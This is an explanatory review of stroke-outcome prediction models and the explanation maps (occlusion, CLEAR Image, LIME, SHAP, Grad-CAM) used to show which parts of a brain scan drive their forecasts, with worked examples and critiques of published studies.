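# Can clinicians trust and act on image explanations of stroke-outcome predictions?

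## What do stroke-outcome models predict, and how do they compare with neurologists?

A stroke-outcome model is a computer program that estimates how disabled a patient will be about three months after a stroke. It uses information the hospital has in the first hours or days, and many recent models use the brain scan itself. These models reduce hundreds of thousands of image points to one probability, which doesn't show which parts of the scan influenced it. Researchers therefore often add a second computation that colours the most influential parts. The coloured image is called an explanation map, heatmap or saliency map. How a clinician can use it depends first on what the model predicts and how well.

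### The disease and the outcome scale

In an ischaemic stroke, a clot blocks an artery to the brain, and the tissue beyond the clot begins to die. *Outcome prediction and individualized treatment effect estimation* (Herzog, Bühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that ischaemic strokes make up more than 80% of all strokes. Up to 46% of ischaemic strokes involve a large artery, and these patients have about twice the risk of lasting disability or death. Their main treatment is thrombectomy, in which a specialist threads a catheter up to the clot and removes it. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) lists thrombectomy as standard treatment for large-artery strokes and extends it to some patients who have already lost a larger area of tissue. Even when the procedure succeeds, only about half of patients do well, and the models are designed to predict which patients will.

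Most models predict a patient's score on the modified Rankin Scale (mRS), which staff fill in by telephone or at a clinic visit. *Machine learning is an effective method to predict the 3-month prognosis* describes the grades. A patient at 0 has no symptoms, and one at 1 has symptoms but no significant disability. A patient at 2 cannot do everything they used to do but manages daily life alone. Grades 3 to 5 mean a growing need for help, up to constant care, and 6 is death. Researchers usually call 0–2 a favourable outcome and 3–6 an unfavourable one.

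The cut gives the model a simple yes-or-no target but discards detail. It puts a patient who needs some help around the house in the same class as one who has died, and it may separate two patients who live much the same life. Te Nijenhuis, van der Sluijs and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating cross-sectional imaging data into functional outcome prediction models*, call the two-way mRS a rather noisy measure because the procedure and three months of life come between the scan and the score, so no model could predict it perfectly. Some groups also use a different cut. Raeisadigh, Müller and Hedjoudje (2026), in *Interpretable Multimodal MRI–Clinical Fusion for Functional Outcome Prediction After Acute Ischemic Stroke*, count only 0–1 as favourable, so their figures are not directly comparable with the rest.

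The models use clinical data and CT or MRI scans. The clinical data include age, illnesses, disability before the stroke and the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale (NIHSS), a bedside score of severity on which higher is worse. Diffusion-weighted imaging (DWI) is an MRI technique sensitive to the movement of water. Water moves more slowly in freshly injured brain tissue, so the injury looks bright. The ADC map, which software calculates from the diffusion scan, measures that movement, and the same injury looks dark on it.

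### From scan to probability

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the scan. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge or a bright patch. Later layers combine the responses into larger patterns, and the last layer turns them into a number, the prediction. Training adjusts the filters until the predictions fit the known outcomes of past patients.

The University Hospital Zurich group behind much of the work below joins that number to the clinical data in a formula that is easy to take apart. In the version that Herzog and colleagues published in 2025, the chance that a patient ends at grade k or better is

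P(mRS ≤ k) = F(θₖ − xβ − η)

F is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. θₖ is a cut-point for grade k, xβ is a weighted sum of the clinical variables, and η is the single number that the network produces from the scan. In an invented example, the cut-point for grade 2 is 0.5 and a patient's weighted sum is 0.3. If the scan contributes nothing, the chance of a favourable outcome is F(0.2), or 55%. If the network produces 0.7, the chance falls to F(−0.5), or 38%. A neurologist can trace the 0.3 back to age, NIHSS and the other clinical variables, each with its own weight, but can't break down the 0.7 in the same way. Only the clinical part of these "interpretable" models is therefore interpretable, and an explanation map is an attempt to explain the scan's contribution.

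Two common measures of a model's quality are AUC and calibration. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Suppose a model gives two patients who did badly risks of 80% and 40%, and three who did well risks of 60%, 30% and 10%. There are six ways to pair a patient who did badly with one who did well, and the model orders five of them correctly (it puts the 40% patient below the 60% one), so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% will do badly. If all five risks in the example were halved, the order and the AUC would stay the same, but the average predicted risk would drop from 44% to 22%, even though 40% of the patients did badly. A family given the halved risk of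 20% would get a misleadingly low estimate, which the AUC would not reveal.

### Why clinicians want a forecast and distrust a bare one

Patients and families often ask early on whether the patient will live independently again. According to *Machine learning models for outcome prediction in thrombectomy*, the neurologist answers from memory of similar cases. *Validation and simplification of the MR PREDICTS @24H model for outcome prediction* lists rehabilitation planning as another use for a forecast. A forecast might also sway some hard treatment choices, and in the most severe cases doctors and families must decide early what care should achieve.

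Hospitals nevertheless make little use of the prognostic models they have. Hu, van Hoorn and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitators and Barriers of the Use of Prognostic Models*, reviewed 15 studies of acute neurology clinicians' views of these models. Nine studies reported better communication with patients and families as a benefit. Mistrust of the data, loss of autonomy and the risk that people misread a probability were each a concern in three studies. Opacity adds to the mistrust. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care clinicians in Atlanta, and 45 agreed that understanding an AI system's output raises their trust in it. The share of respondents who trusted AI also fell from 75% for stable patients to 44% for critically ill ones. The survey was not specific to stroke, but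 a patient in the first hours of a large stroke is closer to the critically ill group.

Zihni, McGarry and Kelleher, in *Moving Toward Explainable Decisions of Artificial Intelligence Models*, conclude that explainable AI is "a must" for acute stroke care. Interviews in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, a study of software that reads electrocardiograms, support a weaker claim. Most clinicians had no particular wish to know how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed, and one, already overwhelmed, wanted to know less. But nobody can guarantee high accuracy for an outcome three months away. Herzog, Kook and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Versus Neurologists*, note that doctors rarely use simple point scores such as DRAGON and ASTRAL, even though these are easy to understand. The researchers attribute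 this mainly to the scores' neglect of imaging.

### Terms for judging an explanation

An explanation map is a post-hoc explanation, which means that a separate computation explains the prediction after the model is trained, without changing the model. Suppose a trained CNN predicts a 70% risk of an unfavourable outcome for a patient. Grad-CAM might then colour the left insula red, based on the network's internal activity. Occlusion might do the same by covering one patch of the scan at a time and recording how the predicted risk changes. Some researchers instead compute region importance, which gives each whole brain region, such as the insula or thalamus, a single score.

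Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how well it matches what a clinician expects to see. If the 70% came from wide ventricles, a common sign of an ageing brain, a map that colours only the fresh injury is unfaithful but plausible, since any neurologist expects the injury to matter. A map that colours a strip of skull is implausible, but it may be entirely faithful to a model that has picked up some quirk of the scanner.

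Appropriate reliance means that the clinician follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Suppose a neurologist expects a patient to recover, but the model predicts dependence. The neurologist should reconsider if the model is right, but keep the original forecast if the model is wrong because of an old scar. Adopting the model's prediction for a patient who would have recovered is over-reliance.

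### The model against five neurologists

How well doctors predict outcomes unaided depends on how fine a forecast they are asked for. In *Comparison of Statistical and Clinical Predictions of Functional Outcome after Ischemic Stroke*, Thompson, Murray and colleagues (2014) collected doctors' informal predictions for 931 patients in Edinburgh. Of the patients who were alive and independent six months later, the doctors had wrongly expected death or dependence for 4%, and five statistical models did about as well. Forecasts just before thrombectomy look much worse. In *Mechanical thrombectomy decision making and prognostication*, Fargen, Kittel and colleagues (2023) reported on 299 patients at 11 centres. The specialist about to operate chose the most likely of three outcome bands (mRS 0–2, 3–4 or 5–6) and was right for 44.2% of patients. Some of the errors came from poor information, since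 the specialists' estimate of the patient's disability before the stroke matched the later hospital record less than half the time.

Herzog and colleagues gave a model and neurologists the same task. Of 578 patients at the Inselspital, the university hospital in Bern, with a clot in the first segment of the middle cerebral artery, 222 remained after exclusions, mostly for missing perfusion MRI (a scan of blood flow). All 222 had undergone thrombectomy or an attempt at it between 2012 and 2017. Their median age was 73.5, their median NIHSS was 13, and 54% had a favourable outcome. The model used ten clinical variables known before treatment, the DWI scan, or both. In cross-validation, which tests the model on patients left out of its training, the AUC was 0.67 with clinical data, 0.73 with DWI and about 0.76 with both. Calibration was good in all three versions.

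Five neurologists from specialist centres in Switzerland, with a median of ten years' experience in stroke, then made forecasts for a random subset of patients. Each forecast the mRS for 50 patients from clinical data, for the same 50 from clinical data and MRI, and for a different 50 from MRI alone. They saw more clinical variables than the model did, and they also saw the perfusion maps. The table gives the share of patients whom the model and the pooled neurologists correctly classified as within or above the 0–2 range, with the published 95% intervals. The last column shows how closely the neurologists agreed with each other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

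| Information | Model | Neurologists | Agreement among neurologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical data | 60% (55.4–64.4) | 60% (55.8–64.2) | 0.21 |
| MRI | 61.4% (56.6–65.6) | 55% (50.8–59.6) | 0.13 |
| Clinical data and MRI | 72% (67.8–76.0) | 64% (59.8–68.4) | 0.22 |

With clinical data the two were level. With imaging the model pulled ahead, and Herzog and colleagues call the difference significant.

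That claim is too strong. The gap between 72% and 64% is four patients out of 50. The published intervals come from bootstrap samples, which are repeated random draws from the test patients. Each sample had a size of 500, which treats the 50 patients as if they were 500 and makes the intervals about three times too narrow. An ordinary 95% interval runs from about 58% to 83% for 36 correct out of 50, and from about 50% to 76% for 32 correct. A patient-by-patient comparison doesn't establish a difference either. Even in the case most favorable to the model, where only the model was right for four patients and only the neurologists were right for none, the p-value is 0.125. The paper cites its narrow intervals as a reason for confidence despite the small sample, so the error affects its conclusions. The model may well be better than these neurologists, but a test on 50 patients is too small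 to show it.

Absolute accuracy matters as much as the gap between the model and the neurologists. Predicting a "favourable" outcome for every patient in the full cohort would have been right 54% of the time. Experienced neurologists who saw only an MRI scan were right 55% of the time. The model at its best still misclassified 14 of the 50 patients, so a clinician using it would get a wrong prediction for more than one in four patients.

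The disagreement among the neurologists is the more reliable finding. They had similar training and assessed the same patients, but agreed only slightly more than expected by chance. When they predicted the exact mRS grade, agreement fell to about 0.07. The prognosis a family hears may therefore depend a good deal on which neurologist is on duty, while a model at least produces the same prediction for the same scan.

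The study also covered only one hospital and one site of blockage, and it did not include patients too unstable or agitated for an MRI scan. The neurologists never saw the model's output, so Herzog and colleagues describe the idea that such models would improve neurologists' forecasts as a hypothesis. The study included no explanation maps, which they planned to add later.

### How much the scan adds

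The increase from 0.67 to 0.76 after adding DWI to the clinical data is larger than most other groups have found. In 2025, Herzog and colleagues used CT scans from 449 patients in MR CLEAN, a Dutch thrombectomy trial. They got an AUC of 0.72 from clinical data and 0.74 after adding CT angiography, a difference well within chance. In a study of 2,927 patients from 17 Dutch centres, te Nijenhuis and colleagues' best model without images used clinical data and radiologists' readings of the scans, and reached 0.84. Adding the raw CT images gave 0.83. Raeisadigh and colleagues, with only 66 patients, got about 0.90 from clinical data and between 0.68 and 0.72 from a single type of MRI scan. Their best combination reached 0.95, but the clinical data alone classified more patients correctly.

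Newer and larger networks have not improved predictions much. *Advanced Multimodal AI for Predicting Long-Term Functional Outcomes After Ischemic Stroke* (McBride, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that combines a head CT, admission notes and structured clinical data. The model predicted three-month outcomes with an AUC of 0.84 in 207 patients from a separate hospital. Its AUC was not clearly higher than that of THRIVE, a point score that needs only age, NIHSS and three diagnoses.

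An explanation map covers only the image's contribution to a prediction. If the prediction depends mostly on age, NIHSS and earlier disability, a completely accurate map can still leave out the main reasons for it.

### Neurologists with a score in hand

In a follow-up study, the Zurich group has begun to test whether help from a model improves the neurologists' forecasts. Susanne Wegener, senior author on the 2023 comparison, presented the work at the European Academy of Neurology congress in 2026, and Nicholson (2026) summarised her talk in *Advancing AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Acute Stroke*. The results are provisional because the data are unpublished and the summary omits the number of patients, the number of neurologists and any uncertainty intervals.

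The group used CT angiography data from MR CLEAN to compare predictions from neurologists alone, neurologists with the MR PREDICTS score, and AI models trained on CT. MR PREDICTS is a statistical score based on clinical data and a specialist's reading of the scan. The neurologists alone were right about 60 to 65% of the time, and the AI models did better. The score made less experienced neurologists more accurate but helped very experienced ones little. The neurologists also predicted better outcomes than the patients had, a bias that neither the AI model nor the score showed. They overestimated the benefit of reopening the artery, though they were too pessimistic about older patients and men.

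Nicholson reports that Wegener attributes the neurologists' excess optimism to cognitive bias, but the choice of patients may explain some of it. Only 26% of the 449 MR CLEAN patients in the group's 2025 analysis had a favourable outcome, against 54% in Bern. Neurologists used to seeing about half their thrombectomy patients do well would look too optimistic on the trial's patients even if their reasoning were sound. The Bern results are consistent with this, because the neurologists there erred the other way and missed more of the good recoveries than the model did. The base rate also matters when interpreting the 60 to 65% accuracy, because predicting "unfavourable" every time would have scored 74% if the test cases mirrored the trial.

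Even so, this is the closest stroke research has come to testing what clinicians do with a forecast, and those clinicians saw a score without a map. Adding a map raises three questions that need separate evidence: does the map reflect what the model used, does it indicate whether a particular prediction is right, and does it improve what clinicians do? For example, a map might accurately show that a model relied on the size of the injury, in a patient whose recovery will depend on dementia that the scan hardly shows. The forecast would be wrong, but a neurologist who saw the injury highlighted in the right place might trust it more.

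## How is an explanation map computed, and what does it measure?

An explanation map measures how much each part of a scan influences one trained model's output for one patient. It doesn't measure how badly the tissue is injured or how much the injury will disable the patient. Some methods, such as occlusion and CLEAR Image, alter the scan, while Grad-CAM uses the network's internal activity. These two approaches measure different things, so they can produce different maps from the same model and scan.

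### Covering one block at a time

Occlusion requires no knowledge of the network's inner workings. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early version, in which the researchers covered one part of a photograph after another with a grey square and monitored the classifier's output. They wanted to know whether the network was recognising the object or just its surroundings.

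*Going beyond explainability in multi-modal stroke outcome prediction models* (Brändli, Schneeberger and colleagues, 2025) adapted occlusion to the Zurich group's stroke model. The model uses a DWI scan and clinical data to predict whether a patient's mRS at three months will be favourable or unfavourable. Each scan has 128 × 128 × 28 voxels (three-dimensional image points).

The program first runs the model on the intact scan and records the probability of the predicted outcome. It then covers a block of 18 × 18 × 4 voxels, reruns the model and records how far that probability falls. It moves the block by 10 voxels within the slice, or by 3 slices, and repeats. Covering the whole volume takes about 1,300 runs. The blocks overlap, so several of them cover each voxel, and the program averages their falls to get the voxel's importance. If covering a voxel raises the probability on average,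 the program sets its importance to zero, so the map shows only support for the predicted outcome.

Suppose the model predicts a 70% risk of an unfavourable outcome from the intact scan. Covering one block over the left insula lowers the predicted risk to 55%, and covering an overlapping block instead lowers it to 65%. A voxel that only these two blocks cover gets an importance of 10 percentage points, the average of the two drops (15 and 5). This measures the effect of hiding the voxel's whole neighbourhood, since the program never covers the voxel alone. The map therefore depends on block size. A small block may leave most of a large injury visible, so the prediction hardly changes, while a large block gives a blurred map.

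Occlusion also misses duplicated evidence. Suppose two areas are injured and either injury alone is enough for a near-certain prediction. Covering one leaves the other visible, so the probability stays high and the map colours neither. White, Ngan and colleagues (2021) call this causal overdetermination in *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* and suspect that it is common in machine learning.

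### What goes in the gap

The program has to fill each covered block with some pixel value, and that value can affect the prediction. Fresh injury looks bright on DWI, so a black block hides it. But fresh injury looks dark on an ADC map, so a black block over healthy tissue could resemble a new stroke. The predicted risk might then rise because of the black fill rather than the tissue underneath.

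White and colleagues describe a trade-off between covering part of an image with black pixels and blurring it. Black pixels can make the whole image unlike anything in the training data, and the network's response to such an image may be poor evidence of how much the hidden part matters. Blurring keeps the image more natural, but the blurred part may look so much like the original that the method underestimates its influence.

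Imaging researchers haven't agreed on what should replace the removed parts of an image. *3D ReX* (2025), which presents an explanation method for 3D brain scans, reviews earlier attempts. Two groups found constant values, noise and blurring unsuitable for medical images and generated replacement content instead. Another group used zeros on MRI slices of brain tumours, and its explanations matched hand-drawn tumour outlines well. This match suggests that the explanations are plausible, but it can't establish that zeros are the right replacement, because the network may have used something outside the tumour.

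### Swapping in another patient's tissue

CLEAR Image fills the gap with the same part of a second image, called the contrast image. In the original version, White and colleagues explained why a network had classified chest X-rays as showing fluid around the lungs. A generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images, made a healthy-looking version of each X-ray, and the program swapped pieces of that version into the real X-ray.

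White, Saranti and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting recovery following stroke*, adapted the method to brain scans from PLORAS, a database of stroke survivors' scans and language scores. Their network predicts whether a survivor can describe a picture aloud at a normal level months or years after the stroke, so the outcome is language and not the mRS. The contrast image is a real scan for which the network predicts a low probability of normal language. The program works as follows:

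1. A brain atlas divides the patient's scan and the contrast scan into the same 116 regions.
2. The program replaces some of the patient's regions with the matching regions of the contrast scan, runs the network on the mixed scan and records the probability.
3. It repeats this more than 1,000 times with different combinations of regions.
4. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the recorded probability from the list of regions that kept the patient's own tissue.
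5. The regression coefficient of each region becomes its importance score.

Written out, the regression is

log-odds = c + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₁₆s₁₁₆

where the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), s is 1 for a region with the patient's own tissue and 0 for a replaced one, and β is the region's score. Take a patient for whom the network gives a probability of 96%, which is a log-odds of about 3.2. If the left superior temporal gyrus has an invented score of 2, replacing it alone lowers the log-odds to about 1.2 and the probability to 76%. The output is region importance, which a neurologist can compare directly with what is known about language areas. It doesn't show which part of the region mattered.

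Because the program replaces regions in combination, it can detect the duplicated evidence that occlusion misses. In one of the chest X-rays, the regression had a constant of −4.9, so the healthy-looking version had a probability of about 1%. Restoring a single segment with a score of 11.7 raised the log-odds to 6.8, which is a probability above 99%. Restoring a different segment alone also raised the probability above 99%. With both present, removing either one would leave the probability above 99%, so a method that covers one segment at a time would score neither as important.

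The regression only summarises the network's behaviour, so White and colleagues also measure how well it fits. For the same X-ray, the regression predicted that replacing four particular segments would lower the probability to 0.08. When they ran the network on the altered image, the probability was 0.09, an error of 0.01. They compared their method with LIME and Grad-CAM, which don't include this check. But a small error shows only that the scores describe the network's response to these particular swaps. Using a different contrast image would change the swaps and possibly the scores.

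Suppose the contrast patient's stroke destroyed part of the temporal lobe and spared the frontal lobe. Swapping the frontal regions then exchanges healthy tissue for healthy tissue, so those regions score close to zero even if the network responds strongly to frontal injury. The same regions of the same scan could score highly if the contrast patient had frontal injury. White and colleagues regard this dependence on the contrast scan as a strength, because they think a good explanation gives the reason for one outcome rather than another, and the contrast image specifies the alternative. That position is reasonable, but a clinician can't interpret the scores without knowing which scan served as the contrast.

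LIME and SHAP are general-purpose methods that work on similar principles. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), divides an image into small patches of similar colour and texture and greys out random sets of them. It then fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions and uses the model's weights as the patches' scores. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), scores each feature by its average effect on the prediction when it is added to different combinations of the other features. The scores and a baseline value add up to the prediction.

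Both methods share the filling problem because they need a substitute for whatever they remove. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) replaces LIME's grey patches with synthesised content. LIME's results also depend on how the software divides the image into patches. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise in an image can change the patches, and so change which areas LIME marks as relevant. It offers a tool for drawing the patches by hand. For SHAP, the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature, so software can only estimate the scores for an image. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) compares several ways of doing so.

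### Reading the last layer

Grad-CAM leaves the scan as it is. It uses the feature maps of a convolutional layer, usually the last one. A feature map is a small grid of numbers that are high wherever the scan contains a particular pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the explanation in four steps:

1. For every position in every feature map, the program calculates the gradient, which is how fast the model's score would change if the value at that position rose slightly.
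2. It averages the gradients over each feature map. The average is the map's weight.
3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results, position by position.
4. It sets all negative values to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

In symbols, with Z positions per feature map, score y and value Aₖ(i,j) at position (i,j) of feature map k:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j)

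L(i,j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i,j))

Grad-CAM combines how active a pattern is at each location with how sensitive the score is, on average, to that pattern. It measures this sensitivity with gradients, which describe how the score responds to infinitesimal changes inside the network. Occlusion instead measures the effect of a large change to the scan.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values to show only what supports the class in question. Without that step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object. The method is also fast because it takes one run of the network and a partial backward calculation, while occlusion takes a run for every block.

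The resulting grid is coarse. It had 14 × 14 positions in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used for photographs, and a small stroke may occupy less than one position. Enlarging such a grid gives soft, rounded patches of colour but adds no spatial detail. Brändli and colleagues prefer Grad-CAM to occlusion partly because its maps are smoother, which makes them easier to look at but doesn't show that they are accurate.

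Averaging the gradients can also put colour in the wrong place. If a feature map has a value of 1 at two positions, and the gradient is 3 at one and −1 at the other, the average gradient is 1. Grad-CAM then colours both positions equally, although the pattern at the second lowers the score. Draelos and Carin identified this problem in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) and proposed multiplying each value by its own gradient, which gives 3 and −1 here. They prove that, if the network ends in a single fully connected layer, their version highlights only locations that raise the score. In such a network, the score is a weighted sum of all the values in the feature maps.

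### Why a map can't check its own score

For one common design, the relation between map and score is exact. Many CNNs end in global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average, followed by one linear layer, which adds the averages up with fixed weights. If the grid has H rows and W columns, the average of feature map k is

aₖ = (1/HW) Σ Aₖ(u,v)

and the score is

z = Σₖ wₖaₖ + b

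where wₖ is the weight of feature map k and b is a constant called the bias. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, applied the same weights to the feature maps before averaging and called the result a class activation map:

M(u,v) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(u,v)

Adding up M over the whole grid gives Σₖ wₖ Σ Aₖ(u,v). The inner sum is HW times the average aₖ, so the total is HW Σₖ wₖaₖ, and therefore

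Σ M(u,v) = HW(z − b)

In this design the gradient of the score is wₖ/HW at every position. Averaging identical gradients loses no information, so the problem that Draelos and Carin describe does not arise. Grad-CAM then yields the class activation map divided by HW, with the negative values removed. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, confirmed this on eight chest X-rays, where the two calculations differed by at most 0.000015 and the highest value in a map was about 31.

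Chapagai and colleagues call such a map a spatial rearrangement of the evidence that the score already summarises. The map's values add up to the score whether or not the score is correct. If a scanner artefact pushes the score up, the total of the full map rises by the corresponding amount. A clinician who sees a high probability and a strongly coloured map is therefore looking at the same evidence twice. The map does add the location of the evidence, which might expose an error if, for example, most of the colour lay outside the brain.

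### A worked example

The displayed map contains less than the full one, because the negative values are gone. A tiny network with two feature maps shows what can go missing. Each feature map has two rows and two columns, and a semicolon separates the rows:

A₁ = [1, 0; 0, 1] with weight 2

A₂ = [0, 2; 0, 0] with weight −1

Suppose A₁ responds to injured tissue, A₂ responds to some sign of a good recovery, the output is the probability of an unfavourable outcome, and the bias is 0. Both feature maps have an average of 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The logistic function converts that to a probability of 62%. The class activation map is [2, −2; 0, 2]. Its values add up to 2, which equals HW(z − b) = 4 × 0.5. The program then sets the negative value to zero and displays [2, 0; 0, 2].

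If the 2 in A₂ becomes 6, the sign of a good recovery is three times as strong. The average of A₂ rises to 1.5, the score falls to −0.5 and the probability falls to 38%. The full map is [2, −6; 0, 2], and its values add up to −2, again as the formula requires. But the displayed map is still [2, 0; 0, 2], so two patients with very different forecasts would have the same picture. (Grad-CAM's own values are a quarter of these in both cases, which doesn't affect the pattern.)

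Some programs draw the map for whichever outcome is more likely, and these would reveal this change. At 38%, they switch to the map for a favourable outcome, where the signs are reversed and the 6 is the only coloured position. Smaller changes would still not show. With a 3 in A₂, the probability is 56%, so the predicted outcome is still unfavourable and the map is the same as at 62%. A clinician could not tell from the colours how close the probability was to 50%, because the program removes the evidence against the prediction.

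### Adding the clinical data

The Zurich stroke model is more complicated than this tiny network. It is a deep transformation model, which is the technical name for the first section's combination of a CNN with a clinical formula. In its two-outcome form,

h = ϑ(B) − xᵀβ

where B is the brain scan, x is the list of clinical variables and β holds their weights. The CNN's output ϑ(B) merges the earlier formula's cut-point and scan contribution into one number. The chance of a favourable outcome is σ(h), where σ is the logistic function.

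The CNN passes its pooled features through two dense layers, where each unit combines all the previous layer's outputs. The identity for class activation maps is exact only with a single linear layer, so this network's map values won't sum exactly to ϑ(B). The map still comes from the same features and trained weights as the prediction, so it can't serve as an independent check.

Grad-CAM needs a further adjustment, because the CNN's output is only one part of h. Brändli and colleagues calculate the gradient of the final probability, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues used the raw score. Let p be the probability of an unfavourable outcome, which is 1 − σ(h). By the chain rule, its gradient at a voxel of feature map l is

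∂p/∂Aˡ = −p(1 − p) × ∂ϑ(B)/∂Aˡ

The clinical variables don't depend on the scan, so they add no term of their own to the gradient. But they affect p, and p(1 − p) multiplies the whole gradient.

Brändli and colleagues print a different derivation, which leaves the clinical variables out of the factor p(1 − p) and lacks the minus sign. Because Grad-CAM discards negative values, a program that followed the derivation as printed would show evidence for a good recovery on a map labelled "unfavourable". The mistake may well be only in the paper, because the group's occlusion maps, which don't use the gradient, highlighted similar regions. That would be unlikely if the Grad-CAM maps had the wrong sign.

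The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every voxel in a patient's map, so it changes the map's brightness but not its pattern. The factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95. For example, two patients with identical scans could both have ϑ(B) = −0.2. One has a clinical sum of −0.2, which gives a 50% risk of an unfavourable outcome. The other is older, was already dependent before the stroke and has a clinical sum of 2.74, which gives a 95% risk. The CNN does the same calculation for both, but the second patient's map is about a fifth as bright.

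Occlusion has a similar property because it also records changes in probability. If hiding a block shifts h by 0.5 toward recovery, a 50% risk drops by 12 percentage points, but a 95% risk drops by only 3.

Most Grad-CAM software hides the difference in brightness by rescaling each map so that its values run from 0 to 1, which Draelos and Carin note is standard practice. Brändli and colleagues describe no such step in their procedure, and they report that some patients' maps are dark. Near-certain predictions should therefore give faint maps in their study, but this is inferred from the formula, and they did not test it.

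The model's certainty probably doesn't explain all the dark maps. Only 75 of the 407 patients had an unfavourable outcome, and the group set the threshold for predicting one to balance false positives and false negatives. A patient could therefore be over the threshold with a risk well below 50%, where p(1 − p) isn't especially small. A map can also be dark because the scan suggested recovery while the clinical data suggested an unfavourable outcome. Grad-CAM would then have discarded most of the scan's evidence. A clinician can't tell these cases apart by looking at the map. Rescaling a faint map to the full colour range would make it brighter, but it would also make a trace of evidence look as important as strong evidence.

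### From five volumes to one picture

The Zurich model is an ensemble of five CNNs. The group trains the same network five times from different random starting values and takes a weighted average of the five predictions, which improves accuracy. Each patient therefore has five three-dimensional maps, which Brändli and colleagues average with the same weights.

The average hides disagreement between the networks. If two of them rely on wide ventricles and three on the fresh injury, the combined map colours both areas, as if the model had weighed both, though no single network did. A neurologist might want to know about the split, because it suggests that the training data didn't determine which feature matters.

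Setting negative values to zero before averaging adds a distortion. For example, if a spot has a value of 3 in two of five equally weighted networks and −2 in the other three, the contributions cancel and the spot has no net effect on the combined h. But the program averages 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0 and displays 1.2, so the spot looks influential because the networks disagree about it. The factor p(1 − p) may also differ between the networks. If each map uses its own network's probability, the least certain network has more influence on the picture than its weight implies.

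In the last step, Brändli and colleagues lay the averaged map over the brain scan and average both from top to bottom, which turns the 28 slices into one flat image. A voxel with an importance of 28 in a single slice then looks the same as a column of 28 voxels with an importance of 1 each. The image also no longer shows height, so a coloured patch could come from the cortex near the top of the head or from the basal ganglia (clusters of nerve cells deep in the brain) several centimetres below it. Strokes in those two places affect patients differently, and a neurologist would need the original slices to tell which one influenced the forecast.

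## What have explanation maps shown in stroke-outcome models?

Explanation maps of stroke-outcome models often highlight tissue outside the infarct, the area of brain that the stroke killed. Some researchers have suspected that their network relied on scanner faults, and others that it had detected something real, such as age-related brain shrinkage. A map can't show which is right because it gives only the location of the evidence. Researchers learned more when they measured the suspected feature directly, or retrained a network on part of the scan and tested it on other patients. So far this work has served model developers, and none of the studies below gave maps to clinicians making a forecast.

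### Colour at the edge of the brain

*An Analysis of the Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zihni, McGarry and Kelleher, 2021) describes a CNN that predicted an unfavourable outcome (mRS 3–6) from ADC maps of patients in the first hours after a stroke. The dataset had 40 patients, nine of whom had an unfavourable outcome. The researchers trained the network on four fifths of the patients and validated it on the rest, where it reached an AUC of 0.92. Grad-CAM's strongest colour followed the outer boundary of the brain, especially at the front. The researchers had expected it to highlight the infarct, because the infarct stands out on an ADC map.

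They concluded that the network was accurate for the wrong reasons. Very ill patients are more likely to move during a scan, which leaves faults in the image. Eddy currents created by the scanner's changing magnetic fields also distort diffusion scans. A network could learn to treat such faults as a sign of severe illness and might then fail at a hospital with a different scanner.

The accuracy itself is in doubt. A 4:1 split of 40 patients leaves about eight for validation, of whom about two had an unfavourable outcome. Pairing each of two patients who did badly with each of six who did well gives 12 pairs, so an AUC of 0.92 (11/12) means the network put one pair in the wrong order. There are 28 ways to place the two patients in a ranking of eight, and two of them put at least 11 pairs in the right order, so a network that ranked the patients at random would do this well about 7% of the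 time. The AUC of 0.99 on the training patients doesn't resolve this doubt, because a network can memorise 32 patients.

The way the scans were selected also weakens the movement explanation. They came from a public competition that accepted only patients whose scans before treatment showed no motion artefacts (Winzeck, Hakim and colleagues, 2018, *ISLES 2016 and 2017*). Slight movement may have gone unnoticed, but patients who moved a lot would have been excluded. Eddy currents could help predict the outcome only if they differed between patients who did well and patients who did badly. That is possible, because the patients came from two hospitals and the images from two scanners of different strengths. If one scanner served sicker patients, its typical distortions would help predict the outcome. Comparing outcomes between the scanners would be a simple way to test this.

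Zihni, McGarry and colleagues tried again in 2022 with 18 patients from a different hospital cohort, eight of whom had an unfavourable outcome. In cross-validation, the network predicted outcomes perfectly for its training patients but very poorly for the others. The researchers then computed Grad-CAM maps for a final network trained on all 18 patients. The maps again showed little emphasis on the infarct, but this time they highlighted the brain's edge, the fluid around the brain and the ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces inside it). The researchers suggested that different software for stripping the skull from the images might explain the change. They also proposed a new interpretation of both studies, that the networks might have been estimating age, because the brain shrinks and the fluid spaces widen as people get older.

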